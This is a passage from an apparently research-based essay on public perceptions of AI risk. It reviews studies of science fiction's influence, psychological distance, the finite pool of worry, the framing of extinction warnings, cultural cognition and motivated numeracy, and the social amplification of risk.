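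More than half of the students said a bad future was easier to imagine than a good one. They described machine uprisings and dictatorships, often referring to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their good futures were vaguer and mostly involved better healthcare or robots that did the housework. Even students who didn't watch science fiction knew its plots from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

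But the students usually didn't treat the films as forecasts. They thought the disasters were exaggerated and that a future with helpful household robots was more achievable. One student thought first of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* but, on reflection, didn't expect anything like them to happen. If people judged likelihood only by how easily they could imagine something, these students should have found a robot uprising more likely than helpful household robots.

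These interviews are good evidence that people can vividly imagine a disaster without expecting one, but they don't show that the image has no influence. Only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and most thought it contained some truth. Films might raise a student's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 1% to 5%, even if the student still calls them exaggerated. Interviews can't show what a student would have thought without the films, and 60 students in one city may not resemble the wider public.

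How often people mention films is also a poor measure of how much films influence them. Fifty of the students brought up science fiction without being asked about it, a far higher share than in the American survey, but they had much longer to talk and the interviewers had invited them to imagine disasters. Some used a film title as shorthand, answering a question about the worst future with little more than "Like the Matrix!" *Science fiction fears?*, by Hughes and Kitzinger, draws on 20 focus groups and 45 interviews to argue that just noting how common such references are can be misleading. Pintér reports that Hughes and Kitzinger's participants often used fiction ironically or critically, to illustrate opinions they already held.

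The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought ChatGPT made the films seem less far-fetched, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were.

### Does fiction make the risk easier to dismiss?

Films could also make people too calm. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots. A few of their students became more positive about AI because they disliked how negative the films were.

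Kitzinger made a related argument in 2010, calling science fiction an "alibi". According to Pintér's summary, she thought scientists blamed public fears of new technologies on fiction so they could dismiss the fears without discussing them. Huang's description of AI warnings as "science fiction" could lead officials to dismiss the warnings in the same way, whether or not he intends it.

None of these studies measured how often people dismiss a risk because it resembles a film. An experimenter could describe the same AI risk to two groups, mention its resemblance to *The Terminator* to only one, and ask both how likely the risk is. If the comparison lowered people's estimates, fiction would be contributing to the calm that PauseAI complains about.

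Many of the Budapest students thought the films' disasters might happen, but not for another 100 to 200 years. Someone with this view can accept that AI may one day threaten humanity and still see no reason to support a law against it now.

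## Psychological distance and limited worry: from climate change to AI

Many of the Budapest students placed an AI disaster a century or more away. Psychologists would call such a disaster *psychologically distant*, meaning that it feels remote in time, place, social relation or likelihood. Wiggins says the public is calm partly because the risk feels abstract and remote. People who think extinction gets too much attention often assume that worry is limited, so fear of a future catastrophe leaves less worry for the harms AI is causing now. Psychologists have tested both ideas mainly on climate change.

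### Are remote things more abstract?

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) measure all four kinds of distance from the self, here and now. A flood can happen next year or next century, hit our town or another continent, endanger our family or strangers, and be likely or unlikely. According to their theory, the further away something is in any of these ways, the more abstractly we think about it.

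*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, we think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, we think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Defenders of the theory explain that an event's abstract features change less with distance. A year ahead, we already know why we are going but may not know where we will stay.

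The theory can explain calm about AI only if distance makes people think of an AI catastrophe abstractly, for example as "the end of humanity" rather than as their own street without water or power. They must also worry less when they think of it abstractly.

Calderon and colleagues tested the first step with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. For each everyday action, participants chose between a description of its purpose and a description of its concrete steps. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. In the experiment on time, some people imagined the actions happening tomorrow and others next year. The table gives the results as effect sizes (d), and its second column shows how much more distant the "distant" version felt.

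| Kind of distance | Difference in felt distance | Original effect on abstract thinking | Effect in the new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social relation | 1.58 | no suitable study to copy | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | 1.98 | no suitable study to copy | 0.03 |

People who imagined next year chose the abstract description for 9.41 of 19 actions on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. People chose abstract descriptions less often for socially distant people because those descriptions sounded more positive, and they preferred positive descriptions of people close to them. This effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded.

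Earlier experiments on the theory had a median of 70 participants, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 4,900. If the true effect is that small, the published positive results were due in large part to luck or selective reporting.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language they answered in, and that some translations changed the meaning of the questions. However, leaving out the roughly 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the estimates, and Calderon's team found no sign that the effects varied by country or language. The commentary's criticism of the checks on felt distance is stronger, because participants in those checks rated distances used in an experiment they had not taken part in. The commentary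 also presents a new study in which distance in time did have an effect.

The new experiments also used only one measure of abstract thinking, but a broader check had similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate when repeated with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals.

Distance in time may have a small effect on how abstractly people think. By the formula used earlier for films, an effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people who think abstractly from 50% to 53%, and only some of those extra people would worry less as a result. This change is far too small to explain why a whole public is calm.

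### Climate change feels closer than researchers assumed

People might still care less about remote harms even if they don't think about them more abstractly. Climate campaigners often assumed that they do. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, recommends telling people about climate change in their own area, such as the growing number of very hot days.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the assumption. In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of American respondents thought it had already begun.

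The review also found that people who see climate change as distant do not necessarily do less about it. In some studies, those who thought it affected faraway places were more willing to support action, possibly out of concern for the people who live there. The 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change felt provided little evidence that doing so increases action. For instance, videos about local damage did not strengthen people's intentions to act any more than videos about damage elsewhere.

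The cognitive psychologist Ben Newell discusses the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). He says he has often used psychological distance in talks because it engages audiences, but he warns against confusing a good story with scientific support. The story could even do harm, because people who hear that everyone else sees climate change as a future problem may see less reason to act. Constant talk of public complacency about AI could have the same effect.

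Newell also questions whether psychological distance explains changes in opinion. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, almost certainly in part because of the bushfires of 2019–20. Newell doubts that saying the fires reduced psychological distance adds anything to our understanding. Similarly, Wiggins expects that a long power cut traced to AI would raise public concern. If it did, people might simply be responding to new evidence of what AI can do.

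### The finite pool of worry

The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who used it in 1991. Suppose a woman has ten units of worry, divided among climate change, money and her health. If a new disease takes five, only five remain for the other three. Pinker makes a similar assumption when he treats anxiety as a finite budget.

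The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people take precautions when they are worried, and that recent personal experience strongly influences how they judge a risk. Few people had such experience of global warming. Weber advised campaigners to raise concern about it carefully, because this might lower concern about other risks, and added that worry alone might not be enough to make people act.

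If the limited-worry hypothesis is right, it can support either side of the AI debate. People may be calm about AI because they are already worried about war and rising prices, or they may worry too little about fraud and job losses because they fear extinction.

### What happened to climate worry in the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test the hypothesis because it suddenly gave almost everyone a new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, only the one about the threat to "you and your family" showed a reliable decrease, with the average answer falling by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Even after three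 months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

Attention to climate change did fall. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of British tweets with a known location contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064% did, a drop of more than half.

Other events could have hidden an effect of the pandemic, since the 14 months between the surveys also included large climate protests and the Australian bushfires. But changes in how serious people thought climate change was did not differ between those who had heard of these events and those who hadn't. A more serious limitation is that Evensen's team asked what people believed about climate change, and people can worry less about it while still believing it is serious.

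Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reports that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too.

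Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, however, took their findings as support for a finite pool of worry. They found that people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger, when the pandemic was worse, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But the number of tweets measures attention rather than worry, and the tweets may have become calmer because different people were writing them.

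Attention may also affect worry in a way that surveys can't detect. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist quoted by CU Boulder (2020), found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening. A survey question about climate change also directs attention to it, so someone who hasn't thought about the climate for months may feel worried when an interviewer mentions it and stop when the interview ends. The surveys therefore show that the pandemic did not reduce how much climate change worries people when they think about it, but not how much people worried between surveys.

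War seems an even harder test of the finite pool of worry. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. However, naturally anxious people may report both a more severe effect of the war and more worry about the weather, and a single survey can't separate this from an effect of the war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite studies that fit the finite pool better, including one in which Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change became less concerned about politics.

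### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether existential risk narratives draw attention away from immediate harms, as critics fear. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

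The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all were false, about three or four would still look true by chance at the usual 5% level.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
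| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the other three rows should show falls, but only one result does. That fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Given that experiment's results, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale is unlikely.

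In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks. The experiments didn't measure worry directly. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. Taken literally, the impact ratings mean that participants consider extinction no worse than job losses or biased decisions. But they may only mean that people rate anything serious highly, and a scale that ends at ten leaves little room to rate extinction far above the rest.

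The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether it draws attention away from those harms, because Hoes and Gilardi reminded everyone of them by asking about them. The climate surveys have the same limitation.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, but they recommend campaigning less on extinction and more on harms closer to daily life. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize people over AI.

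Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

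This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 38% after reading about extinction. Extinction could come last even though it worked almost as well. One theme also has to come first, even if no message persuades anybody to sign. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have needed a group that read no message and a record of who then signed something. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also affects the ranking. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

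Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things unconnected to their own lives. The third barrier resembles psychological distance. The researchers took these barriers from studies of other topics and didn't measure any of them in their message test.

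Trippenbach and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the first barrier. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about inequality or mental health. In focus groups on the theme of children, participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. If people can't face messages about death, both themes should have done badly too. A simpler explanation is that many people don't expect AI to cause extinction, as polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues show. These people would find the extinction message unconvincing without any special barrier.

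Other evidence in the paper supports part of its advice. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until news of suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025. However, the focus groups suggested that people rarely connect the threat to their own jobs with politics and often think it is up to them to retrain, so a message can be compelling without leading to political action.

The paper also advises campaigners to use the availability heuristic, because vivid stories of suicides can make AI a more prominent political issue no matter how common such cases are. Pinker uses the same heuristic to explain alarm about AI. If the paper's advice works, a critic could fairly say that some of the resulting concern comes from a bias, even if the regulation it leads to is sensible.

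### An evening at Harvard

One audience did respond to a direct warning about extinction. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

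*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median had to jump by 20 points if it rose at all. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

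Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. If reminders of death made people reject the message, we would expect some of the newcomers to have lowered their estimates. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so we can't infer from them how the general public would react.

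There was also no control group. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time just because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they sensed what the speaker hoped to hear. A group that heard a sceptic for the same length of time would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the arguments. The second survey came straight after the event, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

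### Which parts carry over to AI

An AI catastrophe that kills everyone would kill the reader too, so it can be distant only in time or likelihood, not in place or social relation. People can have reasons for thinking that it is unlikely or far off. Before blaming psychological distance for someone's limited worry, we would need to know that they care less about the danger than their own forecast justifies. The climate research gives us little reason to assume that they do.

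The finite pool of worry hypothesis explains even less, since the best studies found that worry about one threat did not reduce worry about another. A limited pool of attention is more plausible, and could help explain why so few voters in The Argument's poll named AI among their top two issues.

Critics could be right that extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms, even if they are wrong about individual readers. Parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so attention to extinction could leave less for deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test this. Researchers could test it by counting hearings and news articles on each topic and checking whether those on present harms decline when those on extinction increase.

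## Group identity and cultural worldview as a rival explanation

Writers who attribute the public's view of AI to availability bias or optimism bias usually assume that everyone makes the same error, which does little to explain why two neighbors who read the same news disagree. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains such disagreements by *cultural cognition*, the tendency to judge risks in line with the values of one's group.

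### Two scales of values

Kahan measures values with two sets of statements. The first places people on a scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Egalitarians agree that society should greatly reduce inequality between rich and poor, between races, and between men and women. The second places people on a scale from individualism to communitarianism. Communitarians agree that government should limit individual choices that get in the way of what is good for society.

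Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry and tend to resist claims that an industry is dangerous, because accepting those claims would justify restrictions. Egalitarian communitarians blame the same industries for inequality and accept such claims more easily. On this theory, a factory owner who wants the government to leave business alone should find it easier than a union organizer to believe that AI is safe.

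The theory also explains why people would do this. In *identity-protective reasoning*, people handle evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose coworkers might shun him for worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who might be shunned for calling it a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, so each is better off believing what their friends believe. But everyone is worse off if the whole country forms its beliefs this way.

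Siding with the group is rational for someone who thinks mainly of himself, but much harder to defend for someone who cares about other people. Suppose a law would be worth $10,000 to each of 300 million citizens, and a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. His own expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent, which isn't worth losing a friend over, but the expected gain to the country is $300,000.

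### What the theory predicts

A frightening image should make most people who see it more afraid, or at least no less afraid, whereas cultural cognition predicts that the same information can push people with different values in opposite directions.

Kahan expects people who know more science and reason more carefully to agree with each other less on divisive subjects, because they are better at finding evidence for their own side and explaining away the rest. If people instead misjudge risks because they rely on mental shortcuts, this group should make fewer errors and so agree more.

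Both predictions depend on whether an opinion about AI comes to show which side someone is on. If it does, the theory predicts that people will divide over AI. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, say that very few facts ever become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether cell phones give off harmful radiation.

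### An unfamiliar technology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, is a useful comparison because about 80% of the participants in the study by Kahan's team had heard little or nothing about it. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reported that 90% still had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues gave about 1,500 Americans a brief, neutral description of nanotechnology in December 2006. About 350 others read the same description plus one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

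| | Description only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average view of nanotechnology hardly changed, but the two groups' views diverged. Among people who saw only the description, egalitarian communitarians were, if anything, slightly more favorable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, but among those who read both paragraphs, they were 0.24 points less favorable.

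This is the pattern Kahan predicted, but the evidence for it is weak. The 350 people who read the paragraphs belonged to four cultural types, so each average in the last column probably comes from about 100 people. The researchers also tested for a difference only in the expected direction, which makes it easier to call a result significant.

The study also gives reason to doubt that people will worry less about AI as they get used to it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the journal version, calls this idea the "familiarity hypothesis". Among people who had seen only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can't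 have caused that. Kahan's team concluded that certain people, especially individualists, both seek out new technology and worry less about risks in general.

The Annenberg survey found that heavy users of AI are more hopeful about its overall effect than non-users. Group identity or cultural worldview may also explain this difference. Pollsters could check by asking the same people about an unrelated risk, such as mad cow disease.

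### Do the knowledgeable disagree more?

In the 2012 study, 1,540 Americans rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. Participants also answered questions on basic science and *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers.

Over the whole sample, knowledge made almost no difference to concern about climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk* reports that less concerned people answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and more concerned people answered 12.3. But the trends were opposite in two cultural groups. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were slightly more concerned (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less concerned (−0.12).

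The direction of this result supports Kahan, and many people cite the study as proof that knowledge polarizes, but the effect is small. The correlations are so weak that the gap between the groups is only about one point wider among people who score well above average than among those who score well below. The two groups were more than four points apart on average, so values mattered far more than the interaction between values and knowledge.

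A survey like this can't show what people do with evidence, so Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some saw results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Others saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without one (107 of 128), so the cities with a ban did better. A hasty reader notices the 223 and wrongly concludes that the ban increased crime. Other participants saw the table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong.

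Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, but on the gun ban problem numeracy helped much more when the correct answer suited the person's politics. People whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy scores and 45 points among those with high scores. Kahan calls this *motivated numeracy*. He argues that a numerate Democrat who sees the 223 dislikes the obvious conclusion, keeps calculating and finds the mistake, while an equally numerate Republican is satisfied and stops.

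### The replications

Motivated numeracy has a weak replication record. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication in Australia, six studies that failed to reproduce the effect, and three with mixed results, including one by Persson and colleagues (2021). *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar task on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read the numbers about equally well. This failure is striking because few subjects have divided the parties as sharply.

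Kahan had objected that some replications used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues answered this by testing 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They used five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, politics affected the less numerate more, the opposite of what he had found, though this could have been due to chance.

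One part of the theory held up, since people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Group loyalty, or something that goes along with it, seems to affect how people read evidence, but there is now little reason to think that skill with numbers makes this effect worse.

### Sound reasoning from different beliefs

Even the surviving effect may not involve group loyalty. In work on climate change, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath have argued that the same patterns would appear if people reasoned soundly but started from different beliefs or trusted different sources. Ben Tappin and colleagues have made the same argument about motivated numeracy.

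Take two people who both put the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 20%. They read an article in which a group of scientists calls it dangerous and a business association calls it safe. Ann thinks the scientists are right 80% of the time and that the association's statements are worth no more than a coin toss. Ben thinks the reverse. By Bayes' rule, their estimates become:

Ann: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

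Ben: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

The two readers began in agreement, then moved in opposite directions after reading the same balanced article. Neither made a reasoning error or tried to please anyone, though one of them may be wrong about whom to trust.

General beliefs could explain the nanotechnology result. For example, someone who thinks companies usually fix dangerous products before selling them has a reason not to worry about the risks described in the paragraph on risks. Trust in named sources can't explain the result, because the paragraphs didn't name any.

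Different beliefs could also explain why people check some answers more carefully. A diner adds up a surprisingly large bill again but pays one that looks about right. A Democrat who has read for years that gun laws reduce crime may recheck the 223 for the same reason. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* questions, on broadly similar grounds, whether the effect needs a motive.

Experiments have not settled the matter. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found no motivated numeracy among 1,000 Americans when they grouped them by politics, but did find it when they grouped them by their existing beliefs about gun control. This supports the objection, although participants did no better overall than guessing. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's earlier beliefs about the topic, the advantage of a politically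 welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which supports the loyalty explanation. But they measured those beliefs with a single question, which can't capture everything a person believes about a topic. Druckman himself now gives motivated reasoning a large role. In a 2026 review, *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, Bayes, Druckman and Molden say that motivated reasoning both causes and sustains polarization over climate change.

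### Party and concern about AI

Political division over AI is real but smaller than over climate change. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If concern follows a bell curve in each party, the gap in standard deviations is:

Φ⁻¹(0.53) − Φ⁻¹(0.29) ≈ 0.63

Kahan's two worldview groups differed on climate change by 4.25 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 3.4. That is 1.25 standard deviations, about twice the party gap over AI. The comparison is rough because party and worldview differ. The average hierarchical individualist in the climate study was an independent who only leaned Republican, yet the two worldview groups were further apart than party and ideology could explain. An AI poll that included the worldview questions might also find a wider gap than the one between parties.

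Party affiliation also leaves most of the concern unexplained. If the parties were the same size, 41% of Democrats and Republicans combined would call the risks very serious. If Democrats were only as concerned as Republicans, that share would fall to 29%. Group loyalty might account for the 12-point drop, but it could not explain the remaining 29% on its own.

One poll also does not show whether the gap between the parties is growing. Pollsters would have to ask members of both parties the same question for several years to find out. If the gap had been 30 points in 2024, for example, the parties would be converging.

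The evidence on whether information about AI drives people apart is only suggestive. In the 2021 experiment with pictures of the Terminator, people who read both a hopeful and a fearful text supported AI about as much as people who read neither. In the nanotechnology research, averages also stayed level while groups with different values moved apart, so the researchers would need to compare such groups to know whether that happened here. At the Harvard event on extinction, far more people raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them, which looks more like persuasion than polarization, but the audience members may not have differed much in their values.

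Evidence on how knowledge of AI relates to concern about it is mixed. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about certain risks. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned.

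Neither finding tests Kahan's prediction, which is about the gap between groups. For example, among people who know little about AI, 45% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans might be worried, compared with 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans among experts. If each group had equal numbers from both parties, 40% of each group would be worried. Knowledge would appear to make no difference, even though the gap between the parties would be 10 points among people who know little and 40 among experts.

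Republicans' and Democrats' views on regulation must overlap a great deal. In one Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted independent safety standards. If Republicans were a third of the sample, 58% of them would have agreed even if everyone who didn't agree was a Republican.

Agreement on this scale means that party loyalty can't be the main reason Americans want AI regulated. If the demand for regulation is an overreaction, left-wing hostility to business can't explain it, and if the public is too calm, conservatives can't be the only cause. The agreement doesn't refute cultural cognition, because Kahan never claimed that views on every risk come to signal group loyalty.

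Opinions about AI could still become a sign of group membership. Nuclear power now divides Kahan's groups in the same way as climate change, with the widest gap among the most scientifically literate, and his team warned in 2008 that nanotechnology might do the same. Researchers could watch for this by describing a stranger who wants to pause AI development and asking people to guess how the stranger votes. If most people confidently name the same party, the change has happened, and the pressure Kahan describes can begin to take effect.

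## News, institutions and the spread of alarm or reassurance

Few people who worry about extinction from AI have read research on it. Most heard about it from journalists, politicians or friends, who chose what to repeat and what to leave out. Public concern can therefore change because these sources change what they pass on, even if people reason about what they hear as well as before.

### Signals, stations and ripples

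*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why a hazard that technical experts consider minor can have enormous consequences for society. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill nobody, but it led to stricter regulations, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power.

In the social amplification of risk framework, information about a risk event is called a *signal*. It reaches people through *stations*, such as scientists, government agencies, news media, campaigners and friends, and each station interprets what it receives and passes on a new version. The signal can strengthen along the way, which is called *social amplification*, or weaken, which is called *social attenuation*. It tends to strengthen when there is a lot of coverage, experts dispute the facts, the reports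 are dramatic, or the words carry strong associations, as "mushroom cloud" does.

People's responses then have *secondary effects*, which can spread to others. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French makers of the same cheese at first celebrated their rival's misfortune, but worldwide consumption then fell by over 25%, regardless of who made it. A reaction can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

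Attenuation can start with the people who assess the risk. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and water because the public was worried about both. The agency knew that leaded gasoline also released the chemical into the air, but the public heard little about it. Kasperson and colleagues list radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as other serious risks that attracted little concern. They consider some attenuation indispensable, because people could not cope with every risk they encounter, but it can also prevent people from protecting themselves.

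Researchers have paid more attention to amplification than to attenuation. Even Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, put attenuation in parentheses, as something that happens "in some cases". But attenuation could explain much of the calm about AI. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience of a hazard can be reassuring, as with driving. Someone who uses a chatbot every day receives hundreds of reassuring signals about existing systems, but none about the future systems that worry Hubinger.

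### Tests of the framework

Renn and colleagues (1992) compared the physical damage, press coverage, public perceptions of risk, and social and economic effects of 128 hazard events in the United States. Press coverage was roughly proportional to the damage. The number of people exposed to a hazard affected public perceptions more than the number killed or injured, and people were especially concerned when they could blame incompetent management. When the researchers controlled for damage, dread was the only perception still associated with heavier coverage.

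It is sensible to worry about a near miss that exposed a million people, even if nobody died, so these results don't suggest that the public panics at whatever is in the news. But the study can't show whether coverage increased dread or whether journalists wrote more about hazards that people already dreaded.

Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) had people pass information about a controversial antibacterial agent along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people changed them to fit their own views. The same process could spread alarm in one group of friends and reassurance in another. Jagiello and Hills (2018) started their chains with balanced information and found that messages became more negative as people passed them on, especially on topics that people dread. Showing participants the original information again did little to correct this.

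### Two objections

The social amplification of risk framework can describe any outcome after the fact. Rising concern after a warning counts as amplification, falling concern as attenuation, and unchanged concern as the two cancelling out. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory could predict public reactions.

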